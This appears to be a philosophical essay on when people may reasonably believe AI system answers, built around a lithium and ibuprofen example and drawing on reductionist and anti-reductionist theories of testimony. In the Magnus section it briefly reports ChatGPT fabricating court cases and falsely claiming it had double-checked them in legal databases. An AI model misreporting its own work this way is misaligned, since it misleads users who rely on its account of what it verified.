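# When People Should Take an AI System's Testimony on Trust

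## What it means to take a source's word, and how an AI answer is made

A patient who takes lithium for bipolar disorder has a headache and asks an AI system whether ibuprofen is safe. The system answers that ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood, and links to a published study. The patient believes the answer without opening the study and doesn't take the ibuprofen. What would make that belief reasonable?

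The question belongs to the epistemology of testimony, the branch of philosophy that studies how people learn from what others tell them. People learn most things this way, since hardly anyone has watched blood circulate or surveyed the coast of another continent. David Hume wrote in 1748 that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life". The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) quotes this line, but also notes that speakers can lie, make mistakes and express themselves badly. Hearers can seldom check, so a speaker's word alone seems a weak reason to believe something. The same problem arises now that people ask AI systems many questions they once took to a friend, a pharmacist or a reference book.

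In the patient's case the answer is correct. The American drug regulator's label for lithium (FDA, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, December 2018) lists ibuprofen among the non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), which reduce blood flow to the kidneys, so that the kidneys clear less lithium. The margin for error is small, since doctors aim for 0.8 to 1.2 milliequivalents of lithium per litre of blood serum in acute treatment and toxic levels begin at 1.5. *Lithium therapy and its interactions* (Malhi, Bell, Outhred and colleagues, 2020) advises patients on lithium to avoid NSAIDs and describes regular use as worse than occasional use. Wrongly telling this patient that ibuprofen was safe could have done much more harm than a false warning, which would have meant only a headache. But a correct answer does not show that the patient was reasonable to believe it, since the patient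 might have believed a wrong one just as readily.

### Testimony, justification, knowledge and defeaters

In its plain sense, testimony is telling someone that something is so. A friend who reports that your team won last night has testified to the result. Philosophers disagree about how much more the word should require, and the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lays out their positions. C. A. J. Coady counts a statement as testimony only if the speaker has the competence or credentials to make it and offers it as evidence to people who need evidence on an open question. Elizabeth Fricker sets no such limits on the speaker or the subject. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes the speaker's side from the hearer's. A speaker testifies by intending to convey information, while a hearer can receive testimony by reasonably taking an act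 of communication to convey information, whatever the speaker meant. The phrase "AI testimony" relies on the broadest sense, in which testimony is any statement from which a hearer may learn, and leaves open whether a program can testify in any stricter sense.

Justification, which many authors call warrant, is what makes a belief reasonable to hold rather than merely true. If a friend tells you the result of a game, and you know the friend is a careful sports reporter and have no reason for doubt, your belief about the result is justified. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be justified if a stranger volunteered the same result, and much of the debate over testimony comes from the contrast between these two cases.

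To count as knowledge, a belief must also be true, and since Edmund Gettier's arguments of 1963 philosophers have generally accepted that even a true, justified belief can fall short. Suppose the careful friend had for once read last season's results page by mistake, and the team happened to win again last night. Your belief is reasonable, but it is true only by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives Alvin Goldman's well-known example of a driver who admires one of the few real barns in a town that, unknown to the driver, is full of papier-mâché copies. The driver's belief that it is a barn is true and seems justified, but it does not seem to be knowledge. A patient who asks an AI system about ibuprofen is in the same position if the system gets most questions about drug interactions wrong and happens to get this one right.

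A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. Suppose a stranger tells you to turn right at the next corner to reach a petrol station. Ordinarily you may simply do so. But if you then see a road sign for the station pointing left, you have evidence that the directions are false. If the stranger instead mentions having arrived in town an hour ago, you lose your reason for thinking that they would know, though the remark isn't evidence that the station is to the left. The patient could encounter either kind of defeater. A pharmacist might contradict the AI answer, or the patient might click the link and find that the study does not exist. The missing study would remove one reason for believing the claim about ibuprofen, but it would not affect whether the claim is true.

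A defeater can itself be defeated. If the link fails because the journal has moved its website, and a search finds the article at its new address, the patient regains the original reason.

Philosophers also use the word for facts that the believer is unaware of, such as the fake barns around the driver. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a fact can prevent a belief from being knowledge without making the believer unreasonable. The difference matters for AI answers because much of how a system reaches its answer is hidden from the user.

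### How an AI system produces an answer with citations

The system is built around a large language model, a program that generates text one fragment at a time. In training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment. When the patient types a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) point out in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* that developers normally train on text they have separated from its origin. Drug labels, journal articles and forum posts about lithium all affect the same parameters, and no tag records what each contributed.

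Developers then train the model further on ratings. People, or other models standing in for them, compare different answers to the same question, and the training adjusts the model's parameters so that it produces more answers like those that scored well. This can only reward what the raters notice, so raters who never open a cited study will reward a plausible but wrong citation as much as a correct one. Some researchers also train models to cite, mostly by giving them worked examples to imitate.

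*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, distinguishes several ways citations can enter an answer. The model may produce the reference from memory. It then generates the study's title, journal and year fragment by fragment, as it did the sentence about ibuprofen, and nothing in the process guarantees that the study exists. If it doesn't, the reference is fabricated. Shaier and colleagues wrote that the apparent citations of 2023 models frequently matched no document, or matched one that did not support the statement.

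The more common design in the research literature is retrieval before writing. The system turns the patient's question into a search, collects passages from the pages it finds and adds them to the model's input, usually with an instruction to base the answer on them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Schreieder and colleagues note that it does not produce citations by itself. Developers must therefore add a mechanism to link sentences to passages, and it can link a sentence to the wrong passage. A variant lets the model request more searches while it is writing.

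A system can also write the answer first, then search for a page that matches each claim and attach it as a citation. The citation may support the claim even though the page had no part in producing it. Shaier and colleagues accept this, since they want a citation to back up the answer so that a person can verify it, whether or not the cited text was the reason for the output.

Schreieder and colleagues catalogued 126 approaches that drew on outside documents and 25 that drew on the model's memory. Of the 126, 58% retrieved documents before writing, 18% searched afterwards, and 4% searched during writing. In the remaining 20%, the user supplied the documents. The patient sees a sentence with a link beside it whichever method is used. These figures count research papers that the survey found in February 2025, so they are a poor guide to what commercial assistants do now.

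### What the patient might be trusting

"Trusting the AI" can mean relying on the model, on the company that offers it, on the researchers who wrote the cited study, or on the study's support for the claim. Each can fail while the others hold, and different evidence is relevant to each.

Trusting the model means relying on a process that turns questions into answers. Whether that trust is justified depends on how often the process gives true answers to questions of this kind, not on what anyone at the company hoped for.

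To trust the company is to rely on people, in particular on their choices about training and testing and their honesty about the results. A company can also make claims of its own, for instance that its system is fit for medical questions, and philosophers have written about how groups testify. A standard example is a report by the United Nations Population Commission. Its members had divided up the research, so none of them believed some of the combined findings until they read the report, yet the commission seems to have testified to those findings. This example is a weak basis for treating the sentence about ibuprofen, which no employee believed, as the company's statement. The commission's members had done the research and issued the report, whereas it is possible that nobody at the company ever saw the sentence the patient read.

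The researchers who conducted the study are experts, and trusting them is a familiar kind of trust. *Drug-Drug Interactions Between Lithium and Cardiovascular as Well as Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* (2020), a plausible candidate for the study behind the link, analyzed the records of 501 psychiatric inpatients. Of the several classes of drug tested for possible interactions with lithium, only NSAIDs raised lithium levels independently of the other factors. A patient who relies on that finding relies on the researchers' competence and honesty, much as one relies on a botanist who identifies poison oak. But the researchers never addressed this patient, and they had no say in what an AI system would cite them for.

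The last of the four is the link between the study and the answer, which is the easiest to overlook. The abstract of the inpatient study reports on NSAIDs as a class and does not single out ibuprofen. The FDA label confirms that ibuprofen is an NSAID, so the link holds, but it would be weaker for a stronger claim. *Towards a Safe and Effective Lithium Therapeutic Range for Older Adults*, a systematic review, reports that lithium levels rise by an average of 0.121 millimoles per litre with NSAIDs. For lithium, this unit equals the label's milliequivalent per litre. A patient who started at 1.0 and had the average rise would still be inside the range for acute treatment. Some patients have larger rises, and the label accordingly recommends more frequent blood tests. Even so, evidence that ibuprofen *can raise* lithium levels is not evidence that a single tablet *will poison* the patient. A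 system could cite the same study for either claim, and the two citations would look identical on the screen.

The patient can also avoid most of this by checking another source. The NHS's lithium advice page, *Cautions with other medicines*, lists ibuprofen among the medicines to raise with a doctor or pharmacist. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a similar case. Mary tells you that Joan is in Arkansas, but you depend on Mary's word far less once a card from Joan arrives with an Arkansas postmark. Similarly, a patient who has read the NHS page still relies on testimony, but hardly at all on the AI system's.

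### Three questions and four positions

Discussions of AI and trust often run together three questions that the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats separately for human speakers. The first is whether AI output is testimony at all, which depends on what testimony requires of a speaker. The second is whether it can give a hearer knowledge. The encyclopedia's example is Gretchen, who says that the bakery is closed without knowing whether it is. Philosophers disagree about whether her hearer can come to know from her that the bakery is closed, if it is. Many people doubt that a language model knows anything, and for them every AI answer resembles Gretchen's remark. The third question, which is the one the patient faces, is when a person should believe the system's answer.

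Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. People learn the temperature from a thermometer even though it does not testify. A patient with excellent reasons to rely on a system may be justified in believing one of its rare errors, but that reasonable belief would not be knowledge.

Four positions dominate the debate. Reductionists hold that the patient needs positive reasons to think the source reliable, and that these reasons cannot themselves come from testimony. Anti-reductionists hold that the patient may believe what a source says unless there is a defeater. Lackey's dualism requires both that the statement is in fact reliable and that the hearer has at least some positive reasons for accepting it. Others deny that AI outputs are testimony. They argue that to testify is to take responsibility for the truth of what one says, which a program cannot do. On this view, the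 patient's belief needs some other justification, such as the kind of reliability that justifies believing a thermometer reading.

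## The view that trust needs positive reasons

David Hume thought that our reason to believe witnesses comes from experience. He wrote in 1748 that we credit witnesses and historians because we are "accustomed to find a conformity" between their reports and the facts. In a passage that the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, he also denied that anyone could perceive this connection a priori, meaning by reasoning alone.

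Hume most famously used the idea to argue against miracles. A miracle would break a law of nature, and experience supports the laws of nature very strongly. He concluded that a report could establish a miracle only if the report's falsehood would be even more miraculous than the miracle itself. The same reasoning applies to ordinary claims, where a hearer weighs the source's record against the improbability of the claim.

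The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lays out the inference behind this view, which for a claim about lithium would run as follows:

1. This person tells me that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels.
2. This person, or people like this person, have generally been right about such things.
3. So this person is probably right now.
4. So ibuprofen can raise lithium levels.

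Reductionism is so named because it reduces the justification for believing a report to perception, memory and inference, none of which is peculiar to testimony. The hearer perceives some words, remembers how earlier reports turned out and generalizes. Few philosophers still defend anything close to Hume's full version, but many still hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a report.

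The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states this demand strictly, requiring that the reasons not rest on testimony, even indirectly. Reductionists think the anti-reductionist rule, which requires only that there be no defeater, is too permissive. Someone who reads an unknown blogger's claim on an arbitrary website may have no particular reason to doubt it, but believing it on that basis would be irresponsible.

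### Global and local reductionism

Reductionists disagree about what the reasons must show. Global reductionists want reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. If a pharmacist warns the patient about ibuprofen, the patient's inference would be:

1. The pharmacist said that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels.
2. What people say is generally true.
3. So ibuprofen can raise lithium levels.

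Local reductionists want reasons that concern this speaker, on this subject and this occasion:

1. The pharmacist said that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels.
2. This pharmacist is a reliable source on drug interactions, and nothing about the present occasion changes that.
3. So ibuprofen can raise lithium levels.

The global premise averages over very different subjects. Your friends are probably excellent sources on which music they like and worse ones on politics, so their average accuracy isn't much help in judging what they say about either. *Against Gullibility* (Fricker 1994), the best-known defence of the local view, argued that the global premise is neither sufficient nor necessary for justified trust. Even if most statements are true, the circumstances in which a particular statement is made can make it doubtful. The patient could also have good grounds to trust the pharmacist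 without any opinion about how often people in general are right.

### Fricker's case against gullibility

Fricker argued against the claim that a hearer may assume, without evidence, that any speaker is trustworthy unless there is reason not to. She reconstructed an argument for this claim, which starts from the premises that people gain knowledge from testimony and that they generally cannot confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy. They could gain that knowledge only if they had a right to trust without confirmation, so they must have that right. Fricker accepted the first premise but rejected the second. To block the argument, she needed to show only that a hearer can sometimes have independent evidence that a particular speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement.

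Fricker defined a speaker as trustworthy about a statement if the speaker is sincere and also competent, meaning that if the speaker sincerely asserted it, it would be true. She wanted trustworthiness to be a property of the speaker that could give the hearer a reason to believe the claim, rather than something the hearer could infer from the claim's truth. A simpler definition, that if the speaker says it, it is true, would not do this, because it holds of anyone who says something true. A patient who had already read the lithium label would know that a stranger's remark about ibuprofen was correct, but would have learned nothing about the stranger.

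The charge of gullibility rests on the commonsense point that people lie and make honest mistakes, on some subjects very often. If a significant share of statements are false, it is not rational to believe one merely because somebody made it. Fricker concluded that a hearer should always assess the speaker. This means staying alert enough during the exchange to notice and respond to any signs of dishonesty or incompetence, but it doesn't require a background check. Much of this monitoring is unconscious, and afterwards the hearer may be able to say only that the speaker "seemed perfectly normal".

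How closely a hearer must monitor a speaker depends on the subject. A hearer who watches for signs of deceit and finds none may take the speaker to be sincere. Fricker extended the same default to competence, but only on matters that people almost always get right, such as their own names, what they had for breakfast or a familiar object in front of them. On other subjects, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. Drug interactions are clearly one of these other subjects. Fricker also noted that people are less ready to accept a statement without checking credentials when a lot depends on it, as it does for someone taking lithium.

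These defaults depend on contingent facts about people. Fricker held that they would lapse in a community where apparently sincere speakers often lied, even if its language survived. The defaults are therefore hard to extend to a language model without further argument, because a model may not err in the ways people know other people do.

Fricker thought a track record useful, but thought it better for a hearer to work out why the speaker made the statement. When a reliable friend reports seeing flying saucers, the hearer wonders whether the friend has gone crazy, is joking, has fallen for a trick or really saw them, and cannot tell which from the friend's past accuracy alone. In a footnote, Fricker mentioned Bertrand Russell's chicken, which did not understand its feeder's motives and had every reason, given the feeder's perfect track record, to expect food on the day the feeder came to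 kill it.

In "Second-Hand Knowledge" (2006), Fricker also argued that a hearer can gain knowledge by trusting a speaker only if the speaker has that knowledge. Gretchen's remark about the bakery could not pass on knowledge in this way.

Some philosophers doubt that the result is still reductionism. Shogenji (2006) argued in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs* that making trustworthiness the default for any subject already means accepting anti-reductionism. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson argued that an anti-reductionist can also require hearers to be sensitive to warning signs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this last dispute may be mostly about labels. The difference between reductionism and anti-reductionism is real for drug interactions, at least, because Fricker allows no default there and the patient needs a reason to think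 the source competent.

### Objections and replies

C. A. J. Coady made the standard objection to this view in 1992. Suppose I want to establish that people generally tell the truth. I check what Alice says by asking Bill, and check Bill by asking Carly. To check Carly, I must either go back to Alice or Bill, which is circular, or ask Donald, whom I must then check too. I could instead rely only on what I have seen for myself, but that is too little. I have never checked a fair sample of my country's laws, and most people have never seen a baby born. Shogenji calls this the "circular-or-scarce" dilemma.

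One reply appeals to common knowledge about human nature. People who say false things lose their reputations, and most people have little motive to lie about simple matters. But Shogenji points out that we learned much of this from other people too, so the same dilemma applies to this knowledge.

Shogenji's own reply uses probability. The circle arises because the reductionist seems to assume that testimony is credible in order to prove it. Shogenji treats its credibility as a hypothesis and asks whether observation supports it. Suppose you hear that it has snowed in Maine, and people have also told you that southbound trains usually come from there. You then see a southbound train with snow on its roof. Let C be the hypothesis that testimony is generally credible, N the snowy roof, and E the fact that people *said* these things, leaving open whether they are true. By Bayes' theorem:

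P(C | N, E) = P(C | E) × P(N | C, E) / P(N | E)

A snowy roof is more likely if testimony is credible than it would otherwise be, so the fraction is greater than one and seeing the roof raises the probability of C. Suppose, for illustration, that you start out 50% confident in C, and that a snowy roof has a probability of 80% if testimony is credible and 10% if it isn't. P(N | E) is then 45%, and your confidence in C rises to about 89%. You reach this result without assuming that anyone was telling the truth. Shogenji adds that small confirmations of this kind happen all day, whether or not anyone looks for them.

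The reply seems to me to answer the charge of circularity, but it covers fewer cases than C does. The snowy roof also fits the narrower hypothesis that people are reliable about weather and trains. Few patients ever observe anything that would test what they hear about pharmacology.

Fricker gives up the global project of confirming that testimony is generally reliable. She agrees with Coady that nobody could do this without relying on testimony, since every adult's picture of the world rests partly on things they accepted without question as a child. But she thinks the only real problem is whether a hearer can have good reasons to trust a particular speaker, and that the hearer may use everything they already believe to solve it.

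Coady also objected that people don't reason in this way. When he rang the telephone company about a lost bill, an anonymous speaker told him that he owed $165 by 15 June, and he believed it without considering whether the speaker was honest. Reductionists reply that this confuses how people form a belief with what justifies it. They say the justification depends on which other beliefs would support the conclusion if someone challenged it, and Coady presumably had plenty of those about telephone companies and their billing records.

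Young children are a harder case because a three-year-old believes what her parents tell her, and seems right to, but has not lived long enough to gather evidence of their reliability. In 1994 Fricker called this state "simple trust", in which the child cannot yet conceive that a speaker might be wrong. She doubted that it could give the kind of knowledge that requires people to be able to defend their beliefs, though she noted that children learn to lie remarkably early. Her review of Coady's book, *Critical notice* (Fricker 1995), introduced further distinctions. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits her work of that year with the view that adults need positive reasons, while children who are still developing may believe what they hear unless they have a reason not to. Shogenji makes no exception for children, arguing that by the time they can understand testimony,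 they have some grounds for trusting it. To learn that the French word *amer* means bitter, a child has to notice that people say it when they taste bitter things, and those observations are also evidence that people say what is true.

The split standard is more plausible, but it raises a problem for the reductionist. If a child can be justified without reasons, then reasons are not essential to learning from others, and the reductionist has to explain why adults need them. Fricker would answer that an adult knows how speakers go wrong. Someone who ignores that knowledge is gullible in a way that a small child isn't.

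Asking a stranger for directions raises a similar difficulty for adults. You ask a passer-by in a foreign city where your hotel is and hear that it is three blocks down the road. You seem justified in believing this, though you know almost nothing about the passer-by. Tim Kenyon replies for the local reductionist that the context supplies reasons even when the hearer knows little about the speaker. Shogenji appeals to your experience with other strangers. Both replies work well for directions, because you have often followed them and found out whether the stranger was right. They would give you little reason to believe an opinion about lithium that the same passer-by volunteered, and that seems correct.

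Another objection is that people are poor at spotting false testimony, so a duty to monitor would leave them with very little justified belief. Psychologists disagree, however, about how poor people are at spotting it.

### Magnus's five methods

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) asked what reasons a reader could have for believing a chatbot, and argued that chatbots undermine five methods people use to judge claims they find online. The main example comes from ChatGPT 3.5, between its release in late 2022 and the end of 2023. That system answered without looking up documents, so some of the argument does not apply to systems that search for documents and quote them.

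People often believe a claim because it comes from an established authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot could never be one, because it models how people talk and has no independent connection to what they talk about. It is therefore indifferent to truth, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt considered the mark of bullshit. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting.

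Indifference to truth cannot be the whole problem, though, because Magnus is happy to believe a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock. The website is also indifferent to truth, but it is worth believing because it normally reflects the shop's records. Retrieval can connect an AI system to its sources in a similar way. Magnus even describes proper citation as consulting sources through ordinary database operations, which is roughly what a system does when it searches. If the system finds the lithium label and reports it correctly, the patient can rely on the drug regulator's authority. But a language model still writes the sentence, and Magnus warns that other text can pull a model away from the source it is supposed to be quoting.

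Magnus also considers a model that developed an internal representation of the Othello board after Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on records of games. Magnus replies that this model was trained only on games, whereas a chatbot's training data mixes Othello the game with Othello the play. That mixing is a reason to expect errors, but it doesn't show that a chatbot represents nothing except talk.

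People also commonly use style to judge what a speaker knows. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people tend to learn a field's substance while learning its language. Training a model on text produces this fluency directly, so the model's fluency is not a sign of knowledge. The same argument applies to systems that search. If anything, it is stronger for them, because a link to a study is another feature of expert style, and a wrong answer can include one too.

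A reader can also ask whether the content is plausible. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an obscure label from the philosophy of science, and it wrote that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The thesis's name alone shows that this is wrong. Magnus accepts that plausibility can expose absurd answers, but denies that it can support good ones. A plausible assertion from a sincere person may be enough when little is at stake, but a chatbot doesn't distinguish assertions from guesses, so its confident wording is no reason to believe what it writes.

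Someone without medical training can't use plausibility even to filter out false claims about lithium, because "ibuprofen can raise lithium levels" and "ibuprofen has no effect on lithium levels" sound equally reasonable to them. Search helps a little, because the patient can read the quoted passage, and its human author presumably did distinguish findings from guesses.

Calibration means testing a source on what you already know and then trusting it on what you don't. ChatGPT's answers about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis show how this can fail. The thesis is related to the much-discussed argument from inductive risk, which holds that scientists need value judgments to decide how much evidence is enough. When asked about the thesis directly, ChatGPT said it had no information. When asked about inductive risk first, it went on to write several paragraphs about the thesis. Its account of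 inductive risk could be quite good, but its account of the thesis was wrong, so a reader who tested it on inductive risk would have trusted a false account of the thesis. This is less likely with a human expert, because it would be a coincidence if the expert's knowledge ended just where the reader's did.

Only a handful of papers use the label. A system that searches might find them, which would solve the problem in this example, but its reliability would then depend partly on which pages the search returned. A patient who checks that the system knows about blood tests for lithium has tested it on a topic that thousands of good pages cover, and has learned less about how it handles a rare drug combination.

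The last method is to sample several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus objects that asking several chatbots is hardly better than asking one, and that anyone who also consults traditional sources doesn't need the chatbot. The second objection is considerably weaker when the chatbot can search the web, because finding the right page is often most of the work and the chatbot can link to it. Agreement between two AI systems is still weak evidence if both retrieved the same page, and Magnus is probably right that many people will stop at the first answer.

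Magnus does not claim to have proved that chatbots are never worth believing, since there may be other methods, or combinations of these. The paper ends with a rule adapted from the sociologist Harry Collins, that people should not trust chatbots without a reason they can explain clearly. Fricker requires something similar of anyone who believes a speaker on a specialized subject. DuVall (2026), in the master's thesis *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, applies reductionism to language models more directly, but states its result two ways. The abstract says that a model cannot be a credible ordinary testifier, while the introduction allows that people can trust one if they do a lot of work first. The weaker statement fits reductionism better, because reductionism requires reasons for trust but does not rule out any source in advance.

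### When the reasons are themselves testimony

A patient who accepts all this and looks for reasons to trust the system about medicines may find a benchmark score (a result on a standard set of test questions), reviews, and a report from the company. These are all testimony from other people, since hardly any user has run a benchmark. Even the blood test that would reveal a rise in lithium reaches the patient as a laboratory's report. The patient is therefore using testimony to justify trust in testimony, which is Coady's circle again. The problem of scarcity also remains, because the patient's own checks are few and mostly on easy questions.

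The encyclopedia's wording requires positive reasons that do not ultimately rest on testimony. By that standard, the patient has almost no positive reasons to trust the AI system, but also almost none to trust the pharmacist, whose competence the patient infers from a degree and a licence that other people awarded. A condition that rules out trusting pharmacists is too strict to be much help in deciding when to trust AI.

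On Fricker's looser version, a reason is non-circular if it does not rely on testimony from the speaker in question. An independent tester's results meet this condition if the patient has some reason to trust the tester, which may itself include what others have said. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real did not meet it, because he relied on the source he was supposed to be checking. A company's report falls in between. The company is not the model, but it profits if people trust the model, so the patient needs grounds for thinking the report honest, such as outside scrutiny or penalties for false claims.

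A local reductionist can therefore accept benchmark scores as reasons, but they are often weak reasons for believing a particular answer. A score averages over many questions, and Magnus points out that a chatbot's accuracy varies with the topic and the wording, and that developers may have changed the system since it was tested. With a pharmacist, the patient has further reason to believe the answer because they can explain why it was given: the pharmacist trained for years, deals with such questions every week and has no motive to mislead. It is much less clear how to explain a language model's output this way, so the patient is left mostly with a track record, which is the kind of evidence that Russell's chicken had. Fricker excluded from testimony the "barometer" approach, in which someone learns from correlations between a creature's sounds and the world without regarding it as an agent.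 A patient who relies on benchmark scores alone is doing something similar.

The cited page can give a better reason for trust, because it bears on this particular answer rather than on the system's average accuracy. A patient who opens the lithium label and finds ibuprofen listed there is still relying on testimony, but now it is the drug regulator's. The patient has much stronger grounds for believing that the regulator is competent about lithium than that the model is.

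## The view that trust is the default

A patient who turns from an AI system to the regulator's label is still relying on what someone else says. Anti-reductionists find this acceptable because they hold that people may believe what others tell them, much as they believe what they see, without first gathering evidence that the source is reliable.

The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this a presumptive right, which holds unless the hearer has an undefeated reason for doubt. Anti-reductionists and reductionists therefore disagree about cases where the hearer has no evidence either way. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) gives a simple example. You ask a stranger where she grew up, and she says Spokane. You haven't heard of it, so she explains that it is in Washington State and that its weather is nothing like Seattle's. You have no particular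 reason to think her trustworthy or untrustworthy. Anti-reductionists say you may believe her, while reductionists say you should suspend judgment until you find some reason to trust her.

The best argument for the default compares testimony with perception and memory. If you see a cup on the table, you are entitled to believe it is there, even though you couldn't show that your eyes are reliable without using your eyes or another sense. Nor could you test your memory without remembering how earlier tests came out. If people needed independent proof that these faculties are reliable, they would know almost nothing, so most philosophers think people may rely on them until they have a reason not to. Anti-reductionists think the same is true of testimony. Nobody can check more than a small part of what other people say, yet everyone knows a great deal of geography, history and medicine that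 they learned only from others. If that is knowledge, it can't depend on having checked what those people said.

The comparison with perception is imperfect because perception follows natural laws, whereas a speaker chooses what to say and can lie. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises this objection and replies that people with free will can still behave very regularly. That seems true, but it shows only that testimony could be as dependable as eyesight. We still need to explain why it is, and the explanation determines which sources we have a right to trust by default. If that right comes from facts about human beings, it may not extend to trusting a language model.

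### Reid's natural honesty and Coady's Martians

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, gave the classic explanation in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). Reid thought that nature gives people two matching dispositions, one to speak the truth and one to believe what they hear. He thought people tell the truth unless they have some motive to suppress it, so even great liars speak truly far more often than they lie. Reid also argued against Hume's appeal to experience. If people learned to trust from experience, their trust would grow with age, but it is strongest in small children, who have the least experience.

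An adult reading an AI answer is still disposed to believe it, because it is in ordinary, fluent language. But the AI lacks the other half of Reid's pair, the disposition to tell the truth, or at least did not get it from nature. A model might acquire something similar from training on text by people who mostly meant what they wrote, and later training on ratings might strengthen or distort it. Only tests of the model's answers could show whether this had happened, and a patient who appeals to such tests is giving positive reasons for trust, as a reductionist would. Reid's argument therefore does more to explain people's inclination to believe AI systems than to justify it.

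In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady argued from what language requires rather than from human nature. Coady imagined a community of Martians whose reports bear no relation to the facts. A visitor trying to learn their language would have to notice which words they used around things such as trees or water. If their statements never matched their surroundings, the visitor would have no grounds for translating any word as "tree", or even for thinking that the Martians were making reports. Coady concluded that wherever a language for making reports exists, the reports must match the facts to a considerable extent. Hume's question of whether testimony in general is reliable would then already be settled.

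Even among people, this conclusion covers less than it seems to. A community could have a good language because its members speak accurately about trees and food, yet be wrong about medicine for centuries. European physicians who explained illness by an imbalance of the four humours, for example, were still intelligible.

The argument fails more directly for AI, because people had already established the meanings of the words a language model uses. A program that strung together sentences from an English phrase book would produce intelligible statements, and any proportion of them could be false. The patient can understand "ibuprofen can raise lithium levels" because people have used those words consistently, and could still understand it if every drug interaction the model reported were wrong.

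### Burge on intelligible messages

Tyler Burge defended a more ambitious version of the default in "Content Preservation" (1993). Burge's Acceptance Principle is that a person may accept something intelligible that is presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge calls this right an entitlement rather than a justification. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, a justification in this sense consists of reasons, while someone can be entitled without having any reasons or understanding where the entitlement comes from. For example, a child who sees a dog is entitled to believe there is a dog there without having a theory of vision.

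The argument for the principle runs as follows:

1. Intelligible speech or writing is a sign of thought that can be true or false.
2. Such thought is a sign of a rational source.
3. A rational source can be relied on to present the truth.
4. So an intelligible message is a sign of truth, though other evidence can outweigh it.

The obvious difficulty is that lying is often rational. Burge answered that reason has the function of presenting truth regardless of anyone's special interests. A liar may act rationally overall but still works against that function, so a hearer may presume that a speaker is sincere unless there is evidence of special interests.

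Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts this defence of it. Having a function does not guarantee performing it reliably. A rabbit's mechanism for detecting danger may give false alarms most of the time and still be worth having. Much testimony also reports what people have seen, and Burge himself gave up the claim that perception must be reliable even in normal conditions. Graham's most serious objection is that reason's function might be to help people find the truth, but not to make them tell it to others. It is irrational to believe something against the evidence because it is comforting, but someone who lies to prevent a great harm has weighed practical reasons for and against an action and need not be irrational. If Graham is right, people's honesty may depend on contingent facts about human social life that may not hold for other sources.

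Burge's own version would reach further. It applies to any rational source, so it doesn't exclude a language model merely for not being human. Graham remarks that it would make no difference if the speaker were a Martian or an intelligent blob. But Burge thought that intelligible content presupposes a system with beliefs and intentions that interacts with the world, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model is such a system. Anna-Sara Malmgren's *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) divides Burge's default into an entitlement to rely on one's own understanding and an entitlement to rely on the rationality of the source. The patient understands the sentence about ibuprofen as well as ever, so only the source's rationality is in doubt.

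The people whose writing the model was trained on had that rationality, but they did not write this sentence, and a model can combine their words into a claim that none of them would have accepted. If the system retrieves the lithium label and reports it accurately, the claim does have a rational source, the regulator. But the patient still needs some entitlement to assume that the report is accurate, and the regulator's rationality doesn't provide it.

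Whether a hearer is entitled to believe testimony also depends on what they know about its source. On Burge's account, as Graham explains it, an entitlement requires reliability in normal conditions, which for language are roughly the conditions in which people evolved and learned to speak. The hearer keeps the entitlement if conditions change and they have no reason to notice. Someone who reads a health page without suspecting that a program wrote it could therefore still be entitled to believe it. The patient who knowingly asks an AI system has a weaker claim to that entitlement, because they have a reason to wonder whether the usual presumption about speakers applies.

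An entitled belief can be true only by luck, like the driver's belief about the barn. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains that for Burge an entitled belief is knowledge only if the chain of sources behind the statement is a good route to the truth. A belief in a drug interaction that a model made up would fail this condition even if the interaction turned out to be real.

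### Burge on computer proof

Burge extended the argument to machines in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). His main example is the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, a calculation too long for any person to follow. Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem only empirically, as they might know the result of an experiment, because their belief rested on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results.

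Burge disagreed, and held that the printout gave mathematicians an a priori entitlement, one that does not derive its force from observation. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, defend this conclusion and lay out the reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. Halfway through a proof, a mathematician remembers having already proved a lemma (an intermediate result) and relies on it. This is not an experiment on the mathematician's brain. The mathematician believes the lemma because of the reasoning remembered, not because of a premise about how good human memory is.
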